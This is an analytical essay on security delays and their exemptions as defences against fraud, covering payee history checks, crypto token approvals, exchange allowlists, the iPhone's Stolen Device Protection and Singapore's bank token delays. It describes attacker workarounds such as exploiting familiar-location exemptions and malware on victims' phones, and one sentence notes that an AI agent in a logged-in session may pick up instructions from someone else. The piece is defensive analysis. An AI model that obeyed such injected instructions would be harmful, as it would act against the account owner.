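A better test would verify the history without relying on the payer. The receiving bank can often see things that the payer's bank can't, such as the activity on the payee's account. An account's age is weak evidence if the account has hardly been used. In July 2023, a company sent its monthly payroll money, £21,941.51, to a new payee whose account at Metro Bank was 15 months old. The account had never received money from other sources, apart from cash deposits, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4994076*, and the ombudsman thought Metro should have stopped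 the payment. The Service reached the same view in *DRN 5335287* about a NatWest business account that was set up in July 2023 and received £90,000 from a scam victim on one day that November.

A bank should also treat a saved payee as new when its account details change, even if the supplier has been on file for years. The payee's good record applies only to the old account. Lloyds Bank warns businesses with the example of a finance worker who receives an emailed invoice with new bank details for a regular supplier. She updates the saved payee, and at the end of the month the company pays a fraudster.

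### A permission signed 458 days before the theft

Cryptocurrency users can grant a more dangerous kind of advance permission. On Ethereum and similar networks, each token is managed by a program that records how much every address owns. A token approval is an instruction to that program to let another address, called the spender, move up to a stated amount of the owner's tokens. Trading and lending services need approvals to work, so people sign them routinely, often for an unlimited amount. An attacker can also request an approval through a phishing site.

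A transfer under an approval takes three steps:

1. The owner signs the approval, and the token's program records the spender and the amount.
2. At some later time, the spender signs a request to move tokens out of the owner's address.
3. The program checks that the approval covers the amount and that the owner has enough tokens, then makes the transfer.

Only the first step needs the owner. The approval also covers tokens that arrive at the owner's address later. Under ERC-20, Ethereum's common token standard, an approval has no expiry date and lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner cancels it.

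On 2 August 2025, an attacker used this kind of approval to take $908,551 from a victim who had signed it 458 days earlier, on 30 April 2024. Large deposits had reached the wallet on 2 July 2025, a month before the theft. Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks cryptocurrency phishing, publicised the case.

No security delay was running during those 458 days. The approval took effect as soon as the victim signed it, and the attacker could have used it on any later day when the wallet held tokens. It also isn't clear that the attacker was being patient, since software can watch many wallets with little effort and there was little reason to act before the large deposits came. The final month is harder to explain. The attacker may have hoped for more deposits or may have noticed the large ones late.

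A delay when the victim signed the approval would probably have made no difference. Even a seven-day wait would have ended on 7 May 2024, almost 14 months before the deposits, and the victim would have needed to recognise the approval as malicious in that week. An expiry date would have worked much better, because the victim would not have had to notice anything. A 30-day approval would have lapsed on 30 May 2024, and even a one-year approval would have lapsed nine weeks before the deposits.

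A cap on the amount would also have reduced the loss, provided the victim had refused to sign for more than a small sum. Another option is a check at the time of use, such as holding the first transfer under an approval that has been idle for months and notifying the owner. This would be awkward for services that need to move tokens instantly, though few of those transfers would rely on an old, unused approval.

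### Allowlists and the people who can edit them

An allowlist limits withdrawals to addresses that the owner has registered. A thief who gets into the account must add an address before taking anything, and that step is an obvious place for the exchange to put a delay.

In January 2022, attackers got past Crypto.com's two-factor authentication and took about $34 million from 483 customers. According to IT Pro's *Crypto.com confirms $34 million hack caused by 2FA bypass exploit*, the exchange then introduced a 24-hour wait between registering an allowlisted address and the first withdrawal to it. It also began notifying customers of each new address so that they would have time to react.

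A rule like this is especially useful against an attack on many accounts at once. If the attackers had needed to register an address in all 483 accounts, and each owner had only a 1% chance of reporting it within the day, the chance of no reports would have been 0.99^483, or less than 1%. This assumes that the owners act independently, and one report protects the other accounts only if the exchange investigates quickly. A thief who targets a single account is much more likely to go unreported. The address is ready after 24 hours, and the rule, as IT Pro describes it, treats a first withdrawal a year later the same as one the next day.

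Mirani and colleagues advise exchanges to require extra verification the first time money goes to a new address, and to impose a waiting period when someone adds an address to the allowlist. They also advise checking for signs of fraud at every sensitive operation, not just at login, so that a failed login shortly before a transfer, for example, makes the transfer more suspicious. Together these checks give an exchange a chance to catch an address that an intruder added long ago, although the intruder could use up the first-use check with a small test withdrawal. Mirani and colleagues also recommend turning the allowlist on by default for accounts with high balances.

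The list then becomes a target, because anyone who can edit it can choose where the money goes. In February 2025, an attacker took about $50 million from Infini, a digital banking platform that paid yields on cryptocurrency savings. *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reconstructs the theft from the platform's program and transactions. The attacker used an administrative key that Infini believed was stolen, though nobody had established how.

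Infini's program allowed a withdrawal only if the caller held a special role and the destination was on a list of registered addresses. The same key could grant the role and register the address, so the list offered no protection against someone who controlled that key. The attacker did both, then requested a withdrawal, which passed the program's checks.

Barda and colleagues recommend separating those powers, delaying sensitive changes and limiting the size of withdrawals. With separate credentials, a thief who stole the withdrawal key could send money only to addresses already on the list, and a thief who stole the list key could add an address but not send money to it. A delay on new addresses would have given Infini time to react if someone was watching and the stolen key couldn't also cancel the delay. A withdrawal limit would have helped even if nobody was watching, because the attacker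 drained the funds in one transaction.

Mirani and colleagues similarly suggest that customers with large balances use different second factors, such as two hardware tokens, to log in and to move money. The same reasoning supports a third token for editing the allowlist. This is more realistic for a company than for an individual saver, because few people will want to look after three tokens, and storing them together would undo the separation.

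Separate credentials also fail if everyone who holds one relies on the same false information. Attackers stole $1.4 billion from a wallet at the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to sign each transfer. Malicious code in the signing website showed the signers the original transaction but changed the recipient in the one they signed. To catch the change, at least one signer would have had to check the recipient on a device that didn't depend on the website.

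## The iPhone's one-hour delay and its exemption for familiar places

Some exemptions depend on where a request comes from rather than where the money is going. The iPhone's Stolen Device Protection delays certain changes by an hour, but by default only when the phone is away from places its owner often visits.

Apple released the feature in January 2024 to counter thieves who watched people enter their passcodes in bars and restaurants, then stole their phones. With the passcode, a thief could change the owner's Apple Account password, open the passwords saved on the phone and turn off Find My, the service that locates and locks lost devices. One thief made as much as $300,000 this way, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Waichulis recounts in *Security Bite*. In *Is iPhone’s Stolen Device Protection enough to be a gamechanger?*, the security company F-Secure describes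 an American woman who lost access to her Apple account within three minutes of the theft.

### What the hour adds

*About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes two levels of protection that apply away from familiar places. Using saved passwords or erasing the phone requires a face or fingerprint check, with no option to use the passcode instead. Changing the Apple Account password or the passcode requires a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait and then a second check. Apple also blocks these changes on its account website, which would otherwise be an easy way around the wait.

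A change on the iPhone takes effect only if someone passes the second check, whereas a held bunq payment goes out by default. An iPhone thief therefore gains nothing by waiting while the owner is unaware.

A thief without the owner's face or fingerprint can't pass even the first check. The one-hour delay mainly helps when a thief forces the owner to unlock the phone, because the thief would have to keep the owner there until the second check. Fleishman (2026) notes in *Stolen Device Protection may protect you from accessing your own device* that thieves who drug their victims have sometimes stayed with them, but thinks this is rare.

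The owner of a stolen phone also tends to find out much sooner than the owner of a looted retirement account, though acting without the phone is difficult. In a statement on theft protection, Apple (2025) advises owners to put the phone in Lost Mode, which locks it remotely and suspends its payment cards. They can do this from someone else's device with only their Apple Account password, without needing a login code, which might go to the stolen phone.

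### Where the passcode is enough

The extra checks and the delay don't apply in familiar places, where the passcode works as it did before. Apple says these places typically include home, work and "certain other locations where you regularly use your phone". It also says the phone "may end the security delay early" when it detects that it has reached one.

The exemption for familiar places removes every obstacle for a thief who already knows the passcode. The owner has only until the thief reaches such a place to respond, and no time if the phone is stolen in one.

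Waichulis showed that this could happen in a public place. Within about a week of the release, he went to a coffee shop where he worked almost daily, deliberately failed the face check, entered his passcode instead and turned the protection off. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders warned journalists that a favourite café, bar or gym might count as familiar, along with their home and newsroom. Exempting a regular's local bar is particularly risky because thieves were watching people type their passcodes in bars.

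F-Secure tested five iPhones, each with a different home address, to see whether a thief could avoid the delay by going to the victim's home. Standing near the building's entrance or beneath the balcony was enough for the phone to register as being at home, even when the flat was on the fifth or sixth floor. A thief who can unlock the phone can probably find the address, because many people save it in map or delivery apps.

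F-Secure's results suggest that a thief could go to the owner's home and use the passcode there, at least once the phone has registered the home as a familiar place. The Wall Street Journal had concluded the opposite after two weeks of testing, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Apple’s new iPhone Stolen Device Protection feature may have one big flaw*.

F-Secure also argued that the thief might well act before the owner could, because many owners would need a code sent to the stolen phone to log in and lock it. Apple's 2025 advice weakens that argument, since turning on Lost Mode requires only the password. An owner who remembers it and can borrow a phone has a good chance of locking the stolen one in time.

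It is less clear whether the lock would hold at the owner's home. Apple said in 2025 that a thief can't turn off Lost Mode with the passcode while Stolen Device Protection is active. But its support page lists turning off Lost Mode among the actions that require a face or fingerprint when the phone is away from familiar places. Read literally, the page implies that a thief at the owner's home could turn it off with the passcode under the default setting. None of the tests described here settles this.

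### A list the owner can't see

Owners can't check which places are exempt. An Apple spokesperson told Fast Company that "users cannot configure familiar locations", and the phone doesn't display them. The magazine guessed that Apple wants to stop thieves from looking up where to take a stolen phone. That is a reasonable aim, but a thief can usually find the most useful address easily elsewhere on the phone.

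The phone does show part of a related list, Significant Locations, which records places the owner has been. Apple requires owners to turn it on before they can use the protection. Anyone who can unlock the phone can see recent entries. Fast Company found one entry, for a supermarket visited two days earlier. A reader commenting on TidBITS's *Turn On Stolen Device Protection in iOS 17.3* had 84 recorded places from the previous two months but could see only the latest, a restaurant.

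A place listed in Significant Locations isn't necessarily exempt. Others in the TidBITS discussion noted that Apple hasn't explained how Significant Locations relate to familiar places, and one reported that trying to turn off the protection at work still triggered the delay. When a developer asked about this in *Location Services*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer replied that the company doesn't discuss the internal design publicly. Fleishman's phone listed a 7-Eleven that he had parked near once, but that doesn't show his passcode would have worked there. Waichulis and F-Secure tested the exemption itself, so their results are much better evidence.

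The phone can also fail to recognise a familiar place. Fleishman's iPhone treated his home as unfamiliar several times. The Wall Street Journal's phone took a couple of weeks to learn its user's regular places, then stopped recognising the office after the user spent two weeks away. These errors are safe, but they annoy some people enough to turn the protection off. *iOS 26.4* (2026), a blog post about the feature, includes this annoyance among its writer's reasons for planning to opt out.

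### Requiring the delay everywhere

Apple responded quickly to the complaints. In iOS 17.4, it added an "Always" setting that applies the checks and the delay in every location.

| Where someone tries to change the Apple Account password | Default setting | "Always" setting |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar street | Two face or fingerprint checks, an hour apart | Two checks, an hour apart |
| A café that counts as familiar | Passcode | Two checks, an hour apart |
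| Outside the owner's home | Passcode, if the phone registers as being at home | Two checks, an hour apart |

Before the "Always" setting existed, Reporters Without Borders recommended turning on the protection but turning off Significant Locations. Some TidBITS readers believed this made the checks apply everywhere, but the workaround is awkward because Apple lists Significant Locations as a requirement. The "Always" setting applies the checks everywhere without turning off Significant Locations.

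The one-hour delay is a minor inconvenience for most owners, since few people change their Apple Account password often. Losing the passcode as a backup matters more. If the camera breaks or the phone stops recognising its owner's face, someone on the default setting can go home and use the passcode, but someone on "Always" can't use it as a backup even there.

The delay is also a nuisance for repairs and trade-ins. Apple tells owners to turn off the protection before they sell or trade in a phone, and anyone who forgets until they reach the shop may have to wait there for an hour. Readers of MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) complained about this. Owners who choose "Always" must wait even at home, though they can start the hour before going to the shop.

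Fleishman, who works from home and avoids crowded bars, thinks the whole feature can be overkill for people like him. PhoneArena's *A whole criminal supply chain exists* recommends the "Always" setting. That setting makes the most sense for people who regularly use their phones in busy public places, since those places may become exempt without their knowledge.

### What the default is now

Apple seems to have turned the protection on for many more people in 2026, but its announcements are vague. In February, MacRumors reported that iOS 26.4 would enable it for everyone. The *iOS 26.4* blog post disputed this because the screenshot showed a choice between "Turn On" and "Not Now".

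In April, 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* quoted Apple's confirmation, in its notes for businesses, that iOS 26.4.1 would turn the protection on automatically for devices updating from 26.4. 9to5Mac said that ordinary iPhones had already received the change in 26.4, but Fleishman could not find confirmation from Apple. Hindustan Times' later *Apple’s ‘kill switch’ turns stolen phones useless*, based on the Daily Mail, described a worldwide default that followed a campaign by London's police chief.

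Apple's general release notes, *About iOS 26 Updates*, don't mention the change for any version up to 26.6. Its support page says only that the protection "might be turned on by default". The notes for iOS 27, which iClarified published in *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), lead with Siri and parental controls. Owners have to check the phone's settings to be sure whether the protection is on.

The exemption is on by default. According to Apple's *Use Stolen Device Protection on your iPhone*, the extra measures apply only away from familiar places unless the owner chooses "Always". Turning the feature on for everyone therefore also turns on the exemption for everyone who keeps the default setting.

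### Tests without known thefts

F-Secure thought it quite likely that thieves would travel to victims' homes, but it didn't report a case of one doing so. Neither did Waichulis or Reporters Without Borders, nor did Fleishman two years later. In these accounts, people have demonstrated the exemption's weakness only on their own phones.

Someone may still have used it. Fleishman points out that there is no comprehensive police data even on the broader crime of stealing a phone and its passcode, which may have affected dozens of people or thousands. A victim might also know that someone changed the account password but never learn where the phone was at the time.

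A recent rise in UK fraud from stolen devices is a good reason to worry about stolen phones, but it doesn't show that anyone abused the familiar-place exemption. According to BioCatch's *UK banks see 62% spike in scam attempts* (2026), this fraud rose 112% in 2025 at nine financial institutions with more than 100 million accounts between them. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks and took the figure from its customers' data. It doesn't give the number of cases, separate iPhones from other phones or report where criminals used them. In *2026 Digital Banking Fraud Trends in the UK* (2026), it attributes the rise to criminals exploiting "unsecured phones", so many of the victims may have had no delay in place.

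Thieves may also have had easier options than going to the victim's address. Apple calls a thief who learns the passcode a "much more rare threat" than one who doesn't. PhoneArena describes criminals who send fake Apple messages to trick people whose phones have just disappeared into giving up the passcode. It reports that a locked iPhone sells for $50 to $200 and an unlocked one for $500 to $1,000. Until recently, many owners had never turned on Stolen Device Protection, so a thief with the passcode often didn't need to make the trip. As more phones have the protection, the trip becomes more worthwhile.

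### Why a familiar place is weak proof of identity

The exemption makes sense as long as thieves don't respond to it, because a location can quickly lose its value as evidence once they have a reason to go there. In an invented example, owners make 80% of their security changes in familiar places, while thieves who know the passcode make only 2% of their attempts there. Knowing that a request came from a familiar place then cuts the odds that a thief made it by a factor of 40. If thieves start going to victims' homes and make half their attempts there, the factor falls to 1.6.

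A face or fingerprint check tests who is holding the phone, while the exemption depends on where the phone is. An attacker can meet that condition by taking the phone to a familiar place. A housemate or colleague who knows the passcode may already be in one, as may a thief who drinks at the owner's regular bar.

Letting owners edit the list, as one TidBITS reader wanted, would solve only part of the problem. People could remove the bar, but most would surely keep their home, the place F-Secure tested. Apple might do better to drop the hour's wait in familiar places but keep the face or fingerprint check. The check would still block a thief standing outside the building, and an owner at home could change a password immediately. People whose face or fingerprint sensor had failed would need another way to prove who they were.

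Apple could also suspend the exemption when there are signs of theft. It is developing a lock that uses motion sensors to detect when someone snatches an iPhone and then activates Stolen Device Protection, according to MacRumors' *Apple Developing iPhone Anti-Snatching Feature That Locks Stolen Phones Instantly* (2026), which gave no release date. The lock would also check for familiar locations, according to Curry's *Apple May Bring Android-Style Theft Detection to iPhones* (2026). If the exemption still applied after a snatch, a thief who knew the passcode could unlock the phone in a familiar place.

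Exemptions for known devices have a similar weakness. A bank may skip a check because a payment comes from the customer's usual phone, but a criminal can steal that phone or control it remotely. A logged-in session shows that the owner signed in earlier, but an AI agent working in it may since have picked up instructions from someone else.

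## Malware and remote access on the victim's own phone in Singapore

In Singapore, a customer who registers a new phone with a bank has to wait before using it for riskier transactions. Criminals can avoid the wait by taking control of the phone the customer already uses. The bank already trusts that phone, so no delay begins. Theft through the victim's own phone or computer is called on-device fraud.

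Singapore is a good place to study how attackers adapt to security delays because its banks adopted a delay at a known time and the police regularly publish scam figures.

### A wait for new phones

In December 2021, fraudsters sent OCBC customers fake alerts containing links, which seemed to come from the bank's official SMS channel. Many customers followed the links and gave up their account details. By 19 January 2022, the scam had affected at least 469 customers and cost them at least S$8.5 million, according to Malay Mail (2022).

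A thief can use stolen login details to set up the customer's digital token on another phone. A digital token, also called a soft token, is the part of a banking app that approves logins and payments, so whoever controls it can pass as the customer. On 31 December 2021, OCBC put a 24-hour cooling-off period on new tokens. It promised the same for key account changes by the end of January, according to OCBC (2022).

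The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) extended the idea to the whole industry on 19 January. MAS and ABS (2022) gave banks two weeks to delay the activation of a new token by at least 12 hours. Banks also had to remove clickable links from texts and emails, set the default threshold for transfer alerts at S$100 or lower, and send a notice to the existing phone number or email address when someone asked to change it. OCBC later cut its wait to 12 hours to match.

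MAS had wanted some of these changes before the scam. According to a MAS statement republished by Finextra, the regulator had identified improvements in a supervisory review, and banks had agreed to make most of them by June 2022. OCBC made some of them early, including a longer cooling period for new tokens. A second package, MAS and ABS's *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022), required extra customer confirmations and other steps by the end of October.

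It's hard to tell how much the 24-hour wait helped OCBC's customers. They lost most of the money between 23 and 30 December, according to OCBC, and the wait began on 31 December. The wait may have stopped the thefts, or the thieves may have been running out of customers who hadn't heard about the scam.

### Why the old phone is exempt

The token delay begins when someone sets up a token on a new phone. A criminal who controls the customer's existing phone does not need to do that, because the token on that phone is already active. In the loss model given earlier, the chance that this delay applies falls to zero.

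A criminal who controls the phone also makes alerts to the owner less effective, since they may arrive on the device the criminal is using. In September 2023 the police warned of malware that erased the phone's data after making the transfers, according to The Online Citizen's *Android malware scam resets phones, drains over US$7.3 million* (2023). An owner whose phone had just been wiped couldn't easily read an alert, open the banking app or ring the bank, so even a hold on the payment would have been less useful.

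Criminals can get this control with two kinds of software. One is a banking trojan, which is malware that poses as a useful app and steals from the victim's bank accounts. BritCham Singapore's *Advisory on the Emergence of Malware Scams In Singapore* describes a typical case, in which the victim responded to a social media advert for a heavily discounted item and the "seller" sent a link to an Android app from outside the official app store.

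A remote-access tool is legitimate software, used daily by IT support staff, that lets one person see or operate another person's device. A criminal who poses as a helper can persuade the victim to install one, or to share their screen in a video call. SecurityBrief UK reported that some fraudsters in the UK used Apple's FaceTime.

Remote-access tools are harder for a bank to block, because a customer may have one for work. The victim knows that someone else is connected and may approve the payment, so it can be unclear whether the fraud was unauthorised. But the connection can leave signs. In one British investment scam that ran for several months, victims made 90% of the reported fraudulent payments while on a call, and 80% came from devices with multiple displays. BioCatch, which studied the case, said this suggested that many of the payments involved remote access.

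### Cases and losses since 2023

Singapore's police count malware-enabled scams as a separate category. Their figures may leave out thefts in which the victim installed only a legitimate remote-access tool.

| Period | Malware cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | More than 750 | More than S$10 million |
| All of 2023 | About 1,900 | About S$34 million |
| First half of 2024 | 95 to 99 | About S$295,000 |
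| All of 2024 | 289 | S$129.1 million, or about S$4.1 million without one cryptocurrency theft |
| First half of 2025 | 363 | No figure |
| All of 2025 | Between 363 and 917 | Less than S$35.3 million |
| First half of 2026 | No more than 353 | Less than S$9.6 million |

The 2023 totals are calculated from the percentage changes in the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*. Malware accounted for about 4% of scam cases in 2023, and the average loss was about S$18,000, almost the same as in the OCBC phishing scam. Counts for the first half of the year vary slightly between sources. BritCham's advisory gave just over 700 reports and S$8 million in losses.

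The loss figure for 2024 is misleading because it includes one man's loss of about S$125 million in cryptocurrency, which didn't involve a phone or a bank token. He had followed fake links to an interview meeting and run a malicious script on his laptop. Excluding that case, losses fell by almost 90% from the year before.

After the first half of 2024, Vulcan Post (2024) celebrated the near-eradication of malware scams, but cases had already begun to rise again. There were about 190 in the second half of that year and 363 in the first half of 2025, according to askpakdeh (2025), a blog that appears to have reposted a press report. The blog is a weak source, although its count for early 2024 is close to Vulcan Post's. If the 2025 figure is right, malware cases more than tripled in a year, while scams as a whole fell by 26% to 19,665, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam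 and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025).

The figures for the last two periods are upper limits inferred from police rankings. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* doesn't list malware among the ten most common scam types, the tenth of which had 917 cases, or among the five most costly, the fifth of which had losses of S$35.3 million. It does report that malware losses fell significantly, as one would expect in a year without another S$125 million theft. The limits for early 2026 are inferred in the same way from the force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. There were therefore probably slightly fewer malware cases than a year earlier, and far fewer than at the 2023 peak.

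### Whether the wait caused the malware wave

Criminals began stealing through victims' existing phones after banks made it harder to use stolen details on a new one. This sequence is consistent with the token delay having pushed criminals from phishing to malware, but it does not prove that it did.

The timing is only weak evidence that the delay led criminals to use malware, though. Banks were due to have the delay in place by early February 2022, and malware became a major scam type only in 2023. Criminals may have needed a year to find or adapt the software, but a gap that long leaves room for other explanations. The delay was also introduced with several other measures against phishing. If criminals did move to malware because phishing had become harder, the removal of links from bank messages could have pushed them as much as the delay did.

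Malware may also have become easier to get. In 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency analysed two malicious Android apps that impersonated a local business. It judged that they were probably sold as a service, with criminals making small changes to a ready-made kit. If similar kits reached Singapore's scammers around 2023, a wave of malware scams could have followed even without a token delay, but the 2026 analysis doesn't show whether such kits were available then.

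In 2024 malware cases fell by 85% while the 12-hour delay stayed in force, which is better evidence against a simple causal link between the two. Banks even added a face check for riskier token set-ups, which the police said would make it harder for a scammer to set up a customer's token "on his own device". Any incentive the delay gave criminals to use malware on the victim's phone instead wasn't enough to keep it common.

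Phishing also continued, and it gave criminals ways around the token delay that didn't require malware. Police recorded 5,938 phishing cases in 2023, three times the number of malware cases, and 8,552 in 2024. By 2025 these scams mostly involved card payments. Victims entered their card details on a fake site and supplied a code or approved the payment with their own digital token. Some criminals added the stolen card to a mobile wallet on their own phone, and banks have since introduced extra checks on that step.

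Officials didn't blame the delay in any of these statements. In the 2022 announcement, the ABS chairman, Wee Ee Cheong, asked the public to stay vigilant because scams "continue to evolve". In their briefs, the police credit official measures with the fall in malware but don't connect its rise to the token rule.

The delay probably made on-device fraud more attractive relative to phishing for bank logins, since it made only the phishing harder. The public figures can't show how large that effect was. Comparing banks that introduced the delay at different times would be a better test, but OCBC was only about a month ahead of the industry deadline. It would also help to know whether the people behind the malware had first tried to set up tokens on new phones. Case totals can't show this, but the police may know it from their investigations.

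### What brought the cases down

Police attribute the drop in 2024 largely to "several measures" by the government, banks and telecoms companies. The most visible was a trial that Google and the Cyber Security Agency began in February 2024. It automatically stopped Android phones in Singapore from installing potentially malicious apps that asked for sensitive permissions. By December it had blocked 1.6 million installation attempts on 370,000 devices.

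That number is a poor measure of how many thefts the trial prevented. It is more than 800 times the number of malware cases in all of 2023, so the vast majority of blocked installations would surely never have led to a reported theft. The average is more than four attempts per device, so some people must have tried repeatedly.

The case counts are more useful, and suggest the decline started before the trial. There were roughly 190 malware cases a month in the second half of 2023. Vulcan Post reports 60 for the first three months of 2024 combined, so January had at most 60. That is a fall of about two-thirds before Google blocked anything, unless many January cases were reported late or counted elsewhere.

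Other defences could explain the early drop. Banks had responded to the malware wave with apps that won't run on a phone with risky software. This addresses the weakness in the token delay, because the bank no longer assumes that a familiar phone is safe. The police may also have disrupted the groups responsible, or criminals may have moved on. The published counts don't separate these causes.

The trial probably helped after that. Cases fell again, to 35 in the second quarter, and the average loss in the first half of 2024 was about S$3,100, down from roughly S$12,000 a year earlier. The later rise shows the improvement didn't fully last, even though the defences remained. Perhaps criminals found apps that the checks missed, or moved to devices without the checks.

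### Limits that apply to every phone

Some of Singapore's newer measures apply even on a trusted phone. Money Lock, which banks introduced in November 2023, lets customers block online access to part of their savings. A criminal with full control of the phone can't transfer that money online, even if the owner doesn't notice an alert.

At the end of 2024, more than 245,000 customers had locked close to S$20.9 billion. A year later, at least 479,000 had locked close to S$44 billion, or about S$92,000 each. These figures measure use of the lock, not how much money it has saved, and the customers who lock their savings may be the ones least likely to install a suspicious app. But the lock does limit losses. Someone with S$100,000 who locks S$90,000 can lose at most S$10,000 through online banking.

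In October 2025 MAS and the major banks added friction to transactions that drain large sums from accounts with significant balances. The rule depends on the size of the outflow, so it can catch a transfer from a phone the customer has used for years. Banks are also introducing more cooling-off periods for actions such as raising a transfer limit or changing contact details. MAS wants these to give potential victims a chance to reconsider. A criminal who controls the victim's phone might still take smaller sums that don't trigger the rule.

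In the first half of 2023, malware reached savings in the Central Provident Fund (CPF), Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme, in eight cases, with a combined net loss of S$124,000. In September 2024, CPF cut the maximum daily online withdrawal from S$200,000 to S$50,000. Taking S$200,000 now requires four days of withdrawals instead of one, regardless of which phone is used. Members must also wait 12 hours to change their daily limit, bank account or contact details.

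Two features from February 2026 deal with compromised phones more directly. Members can name up to two trusted people who receive copies of important notifications, so alerts no longer go only to a device the criminal may control. This would have been particularly useful to someone like Heide Bartnett, whose email a thief could probably read. Members aged 55 and over can also shut down online services and withdrawals with a "Safety Switch", which they can reverse only in person or through a hotline. It's too early to say how well either feature works.

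### Different trends in other countries

Delays may not reliably push criminals towards on-device fraud. The UK gave banks new powers to delay payments in 2024, but in 2025 remote-access fraud there fell by 41% and malware-related fraud by 46%, according to BioCatch. Reported attempts at social engineering scams, in which criminals manipulate the victim, rose by 62%. These figures come from the same nine institutions as BioCatch's figures on stolen phones.

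This is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because the British rule covers suspicious payments from any device. Unlike Singapore's token delay, it gives criminals no particular reason to prefer the victim's old phone. BioCatch itself says that attackers moved away from technical methods towards social engineering. The company again gives no case numbers, and its data cover only its own customers.

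Malware had begun to decline earlier. According to SecurityBrief UK's account of the previous edition, BioCatch's *2025 digital banking fraud trends in the UK* (2025), malware-based scams had fallen by 27%. The same edition reported the first cases of remote-access fraud on mobile devices, after an iOS update made such access possible. Remote access was therefore spreading to iPhones while malware was declining, which is a good reason to treat them as separate trends.

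BioCatch's figures for other countries are mixed. In the United States, fraudsters used remote access in account takeovers 50% more often than a year before, according to Biometric Update's *BioCatch highlights rise of bots and money mules in new report* (2025). In Spain, account takeover by third parties fell by 52%, but malware had recently increased, FF News (2025) reported. These figures are hard to reconcile with a global decline in on-device fraud.

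In Singapore, as in the UK, most scammers now get money without controlling the victim's device. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026.

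## Callers who pose as bank staff and talk the victim through a hold

If a criminal has already talked the account owner into making a payment, the bank's notice of a hold goes to someone who wants the payment to go through.

Callers who pose as bank staff often talk the victim through a hold by saying that the money in the account is in danger and has to move to a "safe account", which the criminal controls. Some add that the bank's employees are under suspicion, which gives the victim a reason to lie when the real bank calls to check.

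### Two held payments and four phone calls

In July 2024, a Co-operative Bank customer aged over 80 took a call from someone who claimed to be investigating fraud inside the bank. The caller asked him to help trap the culprit by making payments from his account, and promised he would get the money back. The customer tried to send £9,633 on 29 July and £2,380 the next day. The bank held both payments and spoke to him four times, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5892698*.

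Each time, he said he was paying his builder, and he could describe the work, how he had found the builder and why there were two payments. The bank still warned him about impersonation scams. In every call, it asked whether anyone had coached him or told him to lie, and gave the example of someone from "the Police or the bank" who wanted him to move his money somewhere safe. He said no while the scammer listened on the line, even though the example was very close to what was happening.

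The scammer seems to have been unprepared for one question. When the bank asked about the builder's invoice, the call cut out, and the ombudsman presumed that the scammer had ended it to talk the customer through an answer. The customer rang back and answered persuasively, and the bank's adviser had no obvious reason to think it was more than a dropped call.

The bank also put a 24-hour delay on at least one of the payments. The customer asked the bank to release the payment early because he wanted to pay his bills immediately, and it apparently agreed. He realised he had been scammed only when his money didn't come back, and by then most of it had left the receiving account.

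He later argued that the bank should have given him time to think or made him visit a branch. The ombudsman rejected the complaint and thought more time would have made no difference. The victim had still made the second payment nearly 24 hours after the first, and the scammer had told him not to discuss the matter with anyone.

That day between payments is a poor test of a hold, though, because the customer spent it believing that the first payment had served its purpose. To doubt the second, he would have had to accept that he had just lost £9,633. A hold he couldn't waive would have kept that money in his account while he thought. bunq's rule that even its support team can't release a payment early is useful here, because a scammer can tell the customer to ask for an early release.

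The delay applied and he knew about the payment, so in the loss model given earlier, his risk of loss depended only on the chance that he would cancel.

### A story that explains the hold in advance

On 29 March 2024, a Chase customer, Mr B, sent £25,000 to a scammer after calls that seemed to come from three banks. The first caller gave him a security code and said his other banks would quote it when they rang. The next two callers quoted the code, which reassured him, but it proved only that they were working with the first caller.

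In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5341460*, the last caller claimed to be from Chase and told Mr B that Chase's own fraud team was under suspicion. If anyone questioned the payment, Mr B was to say he was paying a builder. Chase did hold the payment, but by then Mr B thought that any intervention might come from someone trying to defraud him.

Chase's warnings also didn't fit the scam. In writing and by phone, it strongly linked bank impersonation to remote-access software, which Mr B wasn't using. When he gave the cover story about a builder, the adviser switched to warning him about rogue traders and intercepted invoices.

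Chase recovered £10,063.92, and the ombudsman ordered it to refund the other £14,936.08 with interest. The Co-op customer had told the same lie about a builder but got no refund, partly because different rules applied. A voluntary industry code let Co-op refuse a customer who had no reasonable basis for believing the caller, while Chase had promised in its terms to give a refund unless the customer should have known it was a trick.

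These rulings determine who bears a loss, not what would have prevented it. Co-op's customer still paid even though the bank's warning described the scam much better than Chase's did.

### Urgency and coaching

Other victims describe similar calls. *The Psychology of Scams*, a report by the British consumer group Which?, draws on 90-minute interviews with 20 victims of APP fraud. The research agency Basis conducted the interviews in July and August 2022. The sample included five victims each of impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams, and all had lost at least £500 by bank transfer.

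Which? found that scammers got victims to pay mainly by creating an overwhelming sense of urgency and by coaching them past doubts and obstacles such as bank warnings. Everyone in the sample had paid, so the study can show how scammers got past warnings but not how often warnings work. Which? was also campaigning for compulsory refunds, which gave it an interest in showing how hard these scams are to resist, but its accounts closely match the ombudsman's cases.

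A hold should work much better against scams that rush the victim than against those that coach the victim. Oliver, one of the interviewees, was rushing to a work meeting when a caller claiming to be from HMRC, the tax authority, threatened him with prison over an unpaid bill. He paid £600 to get off the phone. A one-day hold would have let him think after the meeting. A caller who coaches the victim can continue during the hold for as long as the victim keeps answering the phone.

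These scams can last for months. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (August 2026) describes an 85-year-old customer, given the pseudonym "Helen", who took a call from a man posing as a police officer. He persuaded her to buy gold bars as evidence for an investigation and told her not to contact her bank or talk to anyone. She made eight purchases over five months, handed the gold to a supposed undercover officer, and lost £188,000.

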